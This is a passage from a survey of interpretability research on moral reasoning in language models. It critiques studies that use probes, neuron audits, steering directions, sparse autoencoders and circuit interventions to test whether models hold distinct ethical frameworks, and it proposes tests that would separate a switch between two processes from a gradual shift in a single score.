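The right-hand side projects the dilemma direction onto the plane containing the two foundation directions and squares the length of the result. $S$ is 1 if the dilemma direction lies in that plane and 0 if it is perpendicular to both foundation directions.

At each pair's best layer, the average was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for foundations that were not part of the dilemma. A random direction would give about 0.001. The 7-billion-parameter model had a similar ratio, with averages of 0.090 and 0.032. Dilemma directions therefore partly reflect their own foundations, but about 88% of the average direction lies outside them.

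Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder represents features of the conflict itself, such as tension or a trade-off. It could also come from writing style, because the dilemmas are short narratives while the sentences for single foundations are plain statements. According to the study's analysis, style accounts for much of the separation between the two sets of directions.

Estimation error could also account for much of the remainder. Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated the foundation directions from 30 vignettes that other researchers had written and validated. The cosine between the old and new directions for the same foundation was only 0.07 to 0.21, so they shared at most about 4% (the cosine squared), less than a dilemma direction shares with its two foundations. The new estimates were noisy because they used just five vignettes per foundation. Still, if two estimates of the same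 direction can differ this much, a remainder of 88% does not show that the model has a separate representation of conflict.

The two foundations contributed about equally to the shared part in 14 of the 15 pairs. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that the model represents the conflict rather than an answer it has already settled on. But the study never asked the models to choose. A model that always put care above authority would still have to represent both to process the sentence about the painkiller, so equal contributions are compatible with a firm preference.

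The foundation directions correctly ranked a dilemma above its neutral counterpart in more than 90% of pairs. But when the probes classified dilemmas with the threshold they had learned from single sentences, those for authority and loyalty did little better than chance. A probe's threshold can therefore fail on a new kind of text even when its direction still works. A conflict score like Xu and colleagues' depends on both, because a shift in the threshold changes every probability. Comparing how a probe ranks different versions of the nurse's case is safer than relying on a single probability.

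### Ethical theories across reasoning steps and layers

In the study of reasoning trajectories from the previous section, a judge model divided 100 points among five ethical theories at each of four reasoning steps. Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict this division from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B at the last token of each step. They trained a probe at each of 81 layers and tested the probes on scenarios not used in training.

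Llama's best probe was at layer 63, and its error was 22% lower than that of a baseline that always predicted the average division for the step. Qwen's best probe was at layer 17, and its error was 17% lower than the baseline's. The exact layer probably means little, because probes at 26 of Llama's layers and 14 of Qwen's did almost as well. Training failed at 23 of Qwen's later layers, so the study cannot show what those layers contain.

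By the last token of a step, the model has already written the text that the judge scored, so the probe may detect traces of words such as "duty" or "consequences". *Why2Speak* (2026) warns more generally that activations after an explanation may contain information copied from it. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text would show whether the activations add anything. Probing the activations before each step would also show whether they predict which theory the model is about to use.

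Huang and colleagues also tested whether models that switch theories are easier to persuade. They took 20 trajectories with a stable leading theory and 20 with a changing one, and gave the model three kinds of argument against its judgement. The model reported changing or modifying its judgement in 68% of cases with a stable theory and 88% of cases with a changing one. Most of the difference came from arguments about consequences, which succeeded in 40% of the stable cases and 80% of the changing ones. This suggests a link between shifting reasons and unstable answers, but the sample is small, and the result comes from the models' replies rather than their activations.

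### Individual neurons in Llama 3.1-8B

Instead of training a probe, researchers can examine individual neurons, the units whose activations make up part of each layer's output. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this for 54 moral prompts, including 31 variants of the trolley problem. They used Transluce, a platform that ranks neurons by how strongly a prompt activates them and describes each one with AI-generated text. They labelled a neuron ethical if its description matched a term on a fixed list.

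Between 5% and 6% of the listed neurons had ethical labels, whatever the type of prompt. The highest-ranked of these typically came third in the trolley prompts, compared with ninth in policy questions, role-play and other dilemmas. This difference depended heavily on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. When that neuron was not counted as ethical, the highest-ranked ethical neuron in the trolley prompts typically came sixth or seventh.

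Other highly ranked neurons seemed to respond to the setting. A neuron described as relating to pulling levers was among the top five non-ethical neurons in 7 of the 16 prompts that varied who was on the tracks, and in 1 of the 15 that varied how the trolley could be diverted. All the prompts in the first group contained the word "lever", while most in the second did not. The study included no non-moral prompts for comparison.

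The audit cannot explain divided answers, because the researchers kept only one reply per prompt. In the trolley variants, Llama recommended intervening in 19 replies and not intervening in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11. It would sacrifice one wealthy person to save five homeless people, but would not sacrifice one homeless person to save five wealthy people. This difference could reflect a preference about wealth or ordinary variation between runs, and one reply to each version is not enough to tell which. The neuron rankings also came from different runs than the verdicts, so the researchers could not compare the two within a reply. To study the nurse's case, researchers would need many replies to each wording, with activations and answers from the same runs.

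### Predicting the answer before reasoning starts

Several studies from 2026 examined when a model's final answer becomes readable from its activations. Only the first study below has a separate task on moral or social judgement.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes/no tasks. They used the activations at the last token before the written reasoning to predict the model's final answer. The AUC was between 0.993 and 0.998 on Social Chemistry, where the model judges whether a social behaviour is acceptable, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction.

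The difference fits with how much the models needed to reason on each task. Reasoning changed their accuracy on Social Chemistry by less than 3 percentage points, but it raised one model's accuracy on logical deduction from 65% to 90%.

The Social Chemistry probes reflected the models' own judgements and not just the correct labels. With reasoning, the models agreed with those labels 81% to 89% of the time, so a probe that detected only the labels would have an AUC of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Most models gave the labelled answer to most questions even without reasoning, which suggests that the questions were mainly clear cases, so the high AUCs may not extend to balanced conflicts like the nurse's.

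Even a perfect score of this kind would not explain why a model gives different answers to exactly the same prompt. The activations at the last token of the prompt are the same in every run, apart from small rounding differences, so the probe gives the same output every time. For N, it could at best predict a 50% chance of "report", without identifying which runs will end that way. For M, it could correctly predict 95% under wording A and 5% under wording B, so activations from before the reasoning can help explain peaks that differ between wordings.

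An answer that can be read from a model's activations before it reasons may also be only tentative. Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with a misleading version on a task about historical anachronisms. Every model changed more than half of its answers, although answers on this task could be predicted from the activations with an AUC of at least 0.988 before any reasoning.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of choice, whether a model calls an external tool such as a search engine. In two reasoning models, probes predicted this choice with an AUROC above 0.9 before the first reasoning token. Their performance dropped early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The first prediction matched the last in more than 80% of cases.

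A smaller study, *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), asked Qwen3-8B an everyday question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is obviously to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Jo examined 22 replies with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of them, including five of the six that went on to recommend driving. This could mean that the model favoured walking by default and that its reasoning sometimes overrode that default at a late stage.

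The oracle's answers also depended on how the question was worded. Jo checked it on text that already contained the start of a recommendation to walk. It was right in 2 of 16 cases when Jo asked openly what the model would answer, and in 11 of 16 when the question offered "walk or drive". Researchers who use such a tool to study framing effects therefore have to test how the wording of their questions affects the tool.

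In other tasks, the answer becomes readable only at the end. *Why2Speak* studied a model that can act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes still predicted its decision barely better than a text-only classifier (AUROC of at most 0.68, compared with 0.63). At the end of the reasoning, their AUROC was 0.976. When an answer becomes readable evidently varies with the task or the model, so results on tool calls are a poor guide to moral dilemmas.

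### A decision or the next word

Han and colleagues objected to such findings in November 2026, arguing that a probe that appears to detect the final answer may instead be detecting the option the model is about to mention. A chain of thought that weighs several options also names them, and just before the model writes a name, its activations have to contain the information needed to produce it.

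To separate the next option a model mentions from its final answer, they trained a probe to predict each from the same activations. The main test used artificial logic puzzles and looked at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong option, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. For Qwen3.5-4B, the next-option probe was correct 97% of the time, compared with 23% for guessing. The final-answer probe was correct 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, at 87% for the next option and 24% for the final answer.

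Qwen's final answer became readable from its activations shortly before Qwen wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, accuracy had fallen back to 39%.

The low accuracy for the final answer could also have come from an insensitive probe. To test this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. The probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength, which makes insensitivity less likely. But the model might represent its answer in a form unlike the artificial signal, and the probe could still miss that.

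The objection does not hold everywhere. When Qwen3-8B answered general knowledge questions from MMLU, a probe for its final answer beat the best constant guess by 63 percentage points, and a probe for the next option by 23 points. The probe could read the final answer even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. The two experiments used different models, tasks, probes and positions, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. The logic puzzles had no moral content. MMLU includes some questions about morality, but the study does not report separate results for them.

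The objection applies less directly to Cox and colleagues' probes, because the last token of the prompt is followed by reasoning, not an answer option. But their prompts contained worked examples with a consistent pattern of reasoning. If a model's reasoning about a social behaviour begins with "It is rude to...", the probe could be detecting that upcoming phrase. It would help to check whether the activations predict the final answer better than they predict the tone of the first sentence.

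In the nurse's case, the most useful chains of thought for this test mention both options. Just before the model writes "keep quiet" in a chain that will end in "report", a probe for the next option should give "keep quiet", while a probe for the decision should favour "report" if the earlier text has already made that answer likely.

Resampling from the same point shows how likely the answer is. If 90 of 100 continuations end in "report", a well-calibrated decision probe should give "report" a probability of about 90%. In the invented trace from the previous section, the probe's output should jump after the sentence about the next patient, as the share of "report" answers does. Even a probe that tracks this share closely may be reading activations that accompany the decision without causing it. The researcher has to change those activations to find out whether the answer changes too.

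## Changing activations to test what causes an answer

A network can carry information that doesn't affect its answer. A probe could probably recover the message's length from the activations for the nurse's prompt, as well as the weekday of the error if the nurse mentioned it. The model has to process such details to follow the story, but it may give the same advice whatever they are. Likewise, a probe might detect loyalty perfectly in a model whose advice depends on other considerations.

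To find out, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. One way is to remove whatever lies along the probe's direction. If $\hat v$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the list of activations, the edited activations are

$$h' = h - (\hat v^\top h)\,\hat v$$

If the model then recommends silence much less often, it was using something along this direction. A lack of change is harder to interpret, because the network may carry the same information along other directions.

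Steering pushes the activations along the direction instead. If the answer changes, the direction can influence the choice, although the model may not normally use it. The change also doesn't show that the influence comes from the concept the researcher had in mind. For example, a "loyalty" direction could change the answer by making the model more lenient about everything.

### The steering procedure

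The usual method starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as the same dilemma with and without an instruction to put loyalty first. The researcher records the activations for both at one layer, usually at the last token, and averages the difference over $n$ pairs. This average, scaled to length 1, is the steering direction:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(h_i^{\text{loyalty}} - h_i^{\text{neutral}}\right), \qquad h' = h + \rho\,\bar r\,\hat v$$

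Here $\bar r$ is the typical length of the activations at that layer and $\rho$ is the strength of the push. At $\rho = 0.1$, the push is a tenth as long as a typical activation. A negative $\rho$ reverses the push.

Raw strengths can't be compared directly across models because activations are much longer in some models than in others. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) used a raw strength of 60 in one model and 2 in another, and each was about 14% of the typical activation length in its model.

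Researchers also have to choose the layer and strength using different dilemmas from the ones they report results on. A researcher who tries 30 layers on the nurse's case and reports only the best one could make a useless direction look effective.

Averages can hide how steering changes the answers, so it is best to record the probability of every option. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) do this for three options in *Echoes of Deeds*. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all of it, half or nothing. The prompt also describes an unrelated good, neutral or bad deed from Alex's past. They derived a steering direction from the difference between good and neutral histories, and rotated the option labels so that each label stood for each action once.

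When the prompt gave a neutral history, steering along this direction shifted the choices one way or the other depending on the sign, and stronger steering shifted them more. This effect was larger than that of describing the history in the prompt. It was also larger than the effect of steering along a direction for favourable histories without moral content, so a general response to pleasant text is a less likely explanation.

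Researchers should track non-answers under steering as carefully as elsewhere. Suppose the model recommends reporting the error in 50 of 100 runs before steering. After steering, it recommends reporting in 28, silence in 12 and neither in 60. Reporting has risen to 70% of clear answers, but the number of runs that recommend it has fallen from 50 to 28. Researchers should also test the model on unrelated tasks at every steering strength. If it can no longer do arithmetic, its moral advice may have changed because steering damaged the model generally.

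### Sparse autoencoders

A steering direction usually mixes several things. A direction for care might combine physical pain, children and a sad tone. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that splits activations into narrower parts. It learns to rebuild them from a long list of features, of which only a few can be active at once:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Here $f_i(h)$ measures how active feature $i$ is, $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise. Researchers steer with a feature by adding its direction to the activations.

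In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used existing autoencoders for four models. The one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turns each token's 4,096 activations into about 131,000 features, 64 of which are active. For each of five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), the researchers picked ten features from each layer they sampled, choosing those whose directions were closest to a steering direction for that foundation. GPT-5.1 then described the features based on the web texts that activated them most, and human reviewers corrected about 8% of the descriptions.

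Some features look useful for studying moral conflict. In Llama, one set responds to physical suffering and another to emotional distress. Other features have labels that fit poorly. A feature for polite, expert-style answers is labeled "authority", and its sample text is advice about clutter. A feature for grading the quality of medical evidence is labeled "fairness". The search also found no confident match for loyalty, which the researchers attribute to the limited number of texts. A researcher studying the nurse's case would therefore need to find loyalty features some other way.

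### Steering along moral foundations

In experiments first published in January 2026, Yu and colleagues steered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models and half tuned to follow instructions. They derived a direction for each foundation by contrasting about 200 short descriptions of violations with descriptions of merely unconventional behaviour. They steered at seven strengths from −0.20 to 0.20 and had the models answer a standard questionnaire on moral values. They scored each question by averaging the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

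In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose almost linearly with the strength. At a strength of 0.20, the reported slopes imply a rise of about 0.5 points for the instruction-tuned Mistral model and 0.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 0.03 for the Mistral base model.

The straight lines are weaker evidence than they seem. For each foundation, the researchers considered the layers where the response was close to linear and sloped upwards, then chose the one with the steepest rise. Small pushes in any direction tend to produce nearly linear responses, and about half of all random directions would slope upwards. With dozens of layers to choose from, many random directions would probably meet both criteria in at least one. The study reports no random directions for comparison in its steering experiments, and it reports only how each direction changed the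 score for its own foundation. A direction that raised every rating would therefore look like a success for all five foundations.

Another experiment partly addresses this. The researchers steered the models along the difference between care and authority and measured the effect on a different questionnaire, after subtracting each model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Theory predicts, for example, more concern for others' welfare and less for tradition. Across six measures in each of 14 models, the changes had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 cases, although the measures overlap. Answers to a question about political ideology moved as predicted in only four of the models.

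Steering with the ten closest autoencoder features had a larger effect than steering with the ordinary direction in 17 of 20 comparisons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it also lowered accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU more, by about 3.4 points at a strength of −0.20, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary direction. Across the 11 models tested with ordinary directions, the largest drop at strengths up to 0.20 was 2.25 points.

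None of this shows whether a distribution has two peaks, because the outcome is an average rating.

### Rules and consequences

Shi's October 2026 study looks at judgements of particular acts. Each scenario came with two questions: whether the act was acceptable given a stated rule, and whether it was acceptable considering the outcomes. Shi trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to find one direction for the kind of question and another for the correct verdict. The two directions were almost unrelated in all three models.

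The main steering experiment used Qwen and measured the log odds of "acceptable" against "unacceptable". Pushing the activations along the rule-or-consequence direction by 14% of their typical length raised the log odds by 2.0 for rule questions where the act was acceptable and by 2.9 where it was not. A rise of 2.0 turns a 10% chance of "acceptable" into about 45%. At a slightly lower strength, this direction had more than twice the effect of either of two random directions.

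The same push raised acceptance for all types of question, including those about consequences, so it acted at least partly as a general push towards permissiveness. Shi attributes this to an association between rules and permissive judgements that the models learned in training. That explanation is hard to follow, because the paper elsewhere describes the same push as one towards consequences.

Shi's main argument that steering is not just a general push towards "acceptable" comes from ten scenarios where a rule question and a consequence question have opposite correct answers. Steering corrected three of the ten answers to rule questions, raising accuracy from 40% to 70%, and changed none of the ten answers to consequence questions. If three changes fell at random among the 20 questions, all three would land in the same group about one time in five. As Shi notes, the model may also have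 been too confident about the consequence questions for steering to reverse its answers, in which case a general push would produce the same result.

Two other findings suggest that the direction may matter little when nobody is steering the model. Removing the direction had almost no selective effect on the judgements. On neutral prompts, activations along it did not predict whether the model would reason in terms of rules or consequences (correlation −0.06). Shi therefore claims only that the direction is sufficient to shift judgements, not that it is necessary.

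### The competing-target test

A random direction is a weak baseline because it has no connection with ethics, so even a direction that makes a model talk more about morality in general will outperform it. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (October 2026) proposed comparing each direction with one for a rival framework, built in exactly the same way.

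Their frameworks were Kantian deontology (rules) and act utilitarianism (welfare). The directions came from the difference between an instruction to apply one framework and a neutral request for a decision with reasons. A judge model then scored every reply from 0 to 1 on how well it applied each framework. If $Y_t(v)$ is the score for framework $t$ when the researchers steer with $v$, the specificity is

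$$\text{Spec}(t) = Y_t(v_t) - Y_t(v_{\text{rival}})$$

Suppose the Kantian direction raises the Kantian score from 0.50 to 0.70, and the utilitarian direction raises the same score to 0.68. The specificity is the difference between the two results, only 0.02, so the rise to 0.70 is weak evidence that the Kantian direction has a distinctly Kantian effect.

Xu and Sun averaged the specificity over both frameworks and decided in advance that anything below 1/12 (about 0.083) was too small to be useful. To check that the frameworks could be separated at all, they also asked for each one in the prompt. The table shows the results for 32 new situations, with both columns of scores on the same scale.

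| Model | Separation from naming the framework in the prompt | Separation from steering | Identical replies under both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.02 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.01 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 33% |

Prompts separated the frameworks almost completely, but steering hardly separated them at all. In some cases, steering with the Kantian and utilitarian directions produced identical replies, so no judge model could have told them apart.

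The overlap between the two directions helps explain this. Any two directions can be written as $v_K = s + d$ and $v_U = s - d$, where $s$ is what they share and $d$ is what separates them. If both have the same length and the cosine between them is $c$, then $d$ accounts for $(1-c)/2$ of the squared length. Here the cosine was 0.85 to 0.90, so only 5% to 8% of each direction's squared length reflected the choice of framework. The shared part resembled the effect of telling the model to apply an ethical framework without naming one.

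The steering in the main experiment may have been too weak. The push was only a sixth to a half as long as the average difference between the prompts, and many of Qwen's replies did not change. Xu and Sun therefore repeated the test at the full length of that difference and at twice that length. Most pairs still showed little separation. In OLMo, two pairs exceeded the threshold, at 0.12 and 0.14, but both directions in each pair lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian direction lowered it more.

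Steering along $d$ alone worked better. With $d$ at its normal length, steering produced about a tenth of the separation that prompts did. At greater lengths, it produced between a quarter and four tenths before the quality of the text fell too far. Directions for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which have less in common, passed the test in all three models at twice their normal length, so the test can produce a positive result.

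The study is limited evidence about moral choices because it scored the reasons in each reply, not the verdict. It also used only the most probable reply, so it does not measure the spread of answers. Kantian scores from the main judge and a second judge from another company correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.34), although both judges' scores showed too little separation in the main experiment.

### What this implies for the other studies

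The result casts most doubt on directions that contrast one value with a neutral text. Yu and colleagues used such directions in their main experiments, so their "loyalty" direction may partly represent moral content of any kind. One reason to suspect this is that the representations of loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 of their models. Steering with the authority direction and measuring the loyalty score would show how much of the effect is specific to loyalty.

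This problem affects Shi's direction less, since it comes from the difference between rule questions and consequence questions, and whatever the two share should largely cancel out. But the questions also differ in wording. On a small set of new phrasings, the probe identified the kind of question only 59% of the time, while a simple keyword search was right 75% of the time. A useful comparison would be a direction from two question templates that differ in wording but not in moral content.

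Random directions can also change one framework's score more than another's. In all three of Xu and Sun's models, steering along a random direction of the same length as the framework directions lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. This looked about as selective as steering along $d$ at its normal length. A researcher therefore has to measure how random directions affect the particular outcome of interest, and two random directions are too few to show the range of effects.

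### Looking for a point of divergence

If a model really adopts one framework or the other, there might be a place in the network where the computations for the two diverge. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, May 2026) searched for such places in Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B.

Each layer of these models has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward units, which process it further. The researchers looked for heads whose output predicted the correct answers to both deontological and utilitarian questions, then for units associated with only one of the frameworks. They call a layer a branch point when both frameworks share heads there but use different units. To favour utilitarianism, they blocked the signal from the shared heads to the units specific to deontology and left everything else in the layer alone.

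The test used 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Each reply had to begin with "From a", and the measure was the probability that the next word would be "utilitarian" rather than "deontological".

| Model | No intervention | Favouring utilitarianism | Favouring deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58% | 89% | 16% |

Five of the six interventions worked as intended. The exception was Vicuna, which named utilitarianism less often when the researchers tried to favour it.

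Whether the intervention changes moral reasoning is less certain. The researchers chose the units by how closely they matched the first token of "utilitarianism" or "deontology", then measured the probability of those same tokens, so the method could work largely by making one word more likely. Human annotators did judge that the reasons matched the named framework in 81% of a sample of Llama's replies and 85% of Vicuna's. But a model that starts with "From a utilitarian perspective" would normally go on to give utilitarian reasons, and the researchers did not measure whether the recommended action changed.

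The definition of a branch point was also loose. With the researchers' settings, a layer qualified if it had at least one shared head and the two sets of units differed at all. Meeting this definition makes the blocked connections a workable place to intervene, but it is weak evidence that the model's framework is determined there.

Yuan and colleagues also developed a finer control that sets the balance to any desired shares. At each branch point, it adjusts the activations so that a deontological score minus a utilitarian score equals $\ln(\alpha_D/\alpha_U)$, where $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_U$ are the desired shares. In Llama, the average probability stayed within 5 percentage points of the target at every setting. Stating the desired shares in the prompt worked much worse, with Llama averaging about 10% when the target was 40%.

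This control adjusts a single quantity, and the average changes fairly smoothly with it. That fits one gradual score at least as well as two separate modes of reasoning. Averages can't distinguish these two explanations, as the example of models M and N shows.

### What would support two separate processes

Suppose answers to the nurse's case form two peaks because one process favours reporting and another favours silence. An intervention that makes the first process more likely to determine the answer should move answers from the silence peak to the reporting peak without shifting the peaks themselves. If the model instead compares a single score with a threshold, the intervention should shift the score for every wording.

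A rating scale makes it easy to tell a switch from a gradual shift. If the model rates silence at 2 in half of its runs and at 6 in the other half, a switch turns some of the 2s into 6s, while a gradual shift turns 2s into 3s and 4s.

With two options, the average can be the same in both cases. Here is an invented example with 20 wordings, ten of which produce a "report" rate of 5% and ten a rate of 95%:

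| | Lower peak | Upper peak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 10 wordings at 5% | 10 wordings at 95% | 50% |
| Every score shifts by 2 log odds | 10 wordings at 28% | 10 wordings at 99% | 64% |
| Three wordings switch | 7 wordings at 5% | 13 wordings at 95% | 64% |

The comparison should use log odds, because probabilities near 0% and 100% hardly move when the underlying score shifts, which can make a gradual shift look like a switch. In log odds, the shift is also visible for wordings far from the threshold. Testing several strengths of the activation change helps too, since answers that follow a gradual score should pass through the values in between.

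The direction then has to cause more switches than other directions of the same length. A direction that is no better than random has about a 5% chance ($1/21$) of causing more switches than all of 20 random directions. At least one comparison direction should come from the same procedure as the tested one, such as a direction for compassion if the researcher is testing loyalty. If both directions move the same wordings to the same peak, the effect isn't specific to loyalty. The model should also keep giving the right answer in the control case where even the colleague wants the nurse to report the error, and should not produce more non-answers.

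Even a clean result could come from a single process. The network might compute one gradual score and pass it through a sharp switch, which would make the output jump between two fixed levels. Steering at earlier layers might reveal the gradual score. A pair of interventions would be better evidence for two processes if each weakened the reasons characteristic of one peak without affecting those of the other.

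None of the five steering studies has run this test. Xu and Sun have the best controls but measured reasons in single replies. Shi reports average shifts, as do Yu and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues measured which framework a reply names. La Cava and Tagarelli have the most suitable data, because their three options could show whether probability passes through the middle one, but they define effects as averages over many cases.

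The test would take little compute for a model that answers without reasoning. Twenty wordings, four steering strengths and 22 directions (the one under test, a rival and 20 random ones) make 1,760 prompts, and running each wording once without steering brings the total to 1,780. Each prompt needs only one call if the researcher reads the token probabilities. If the model reasons first and each prompt needs 100 runs, the total rises to 178,000 replies.
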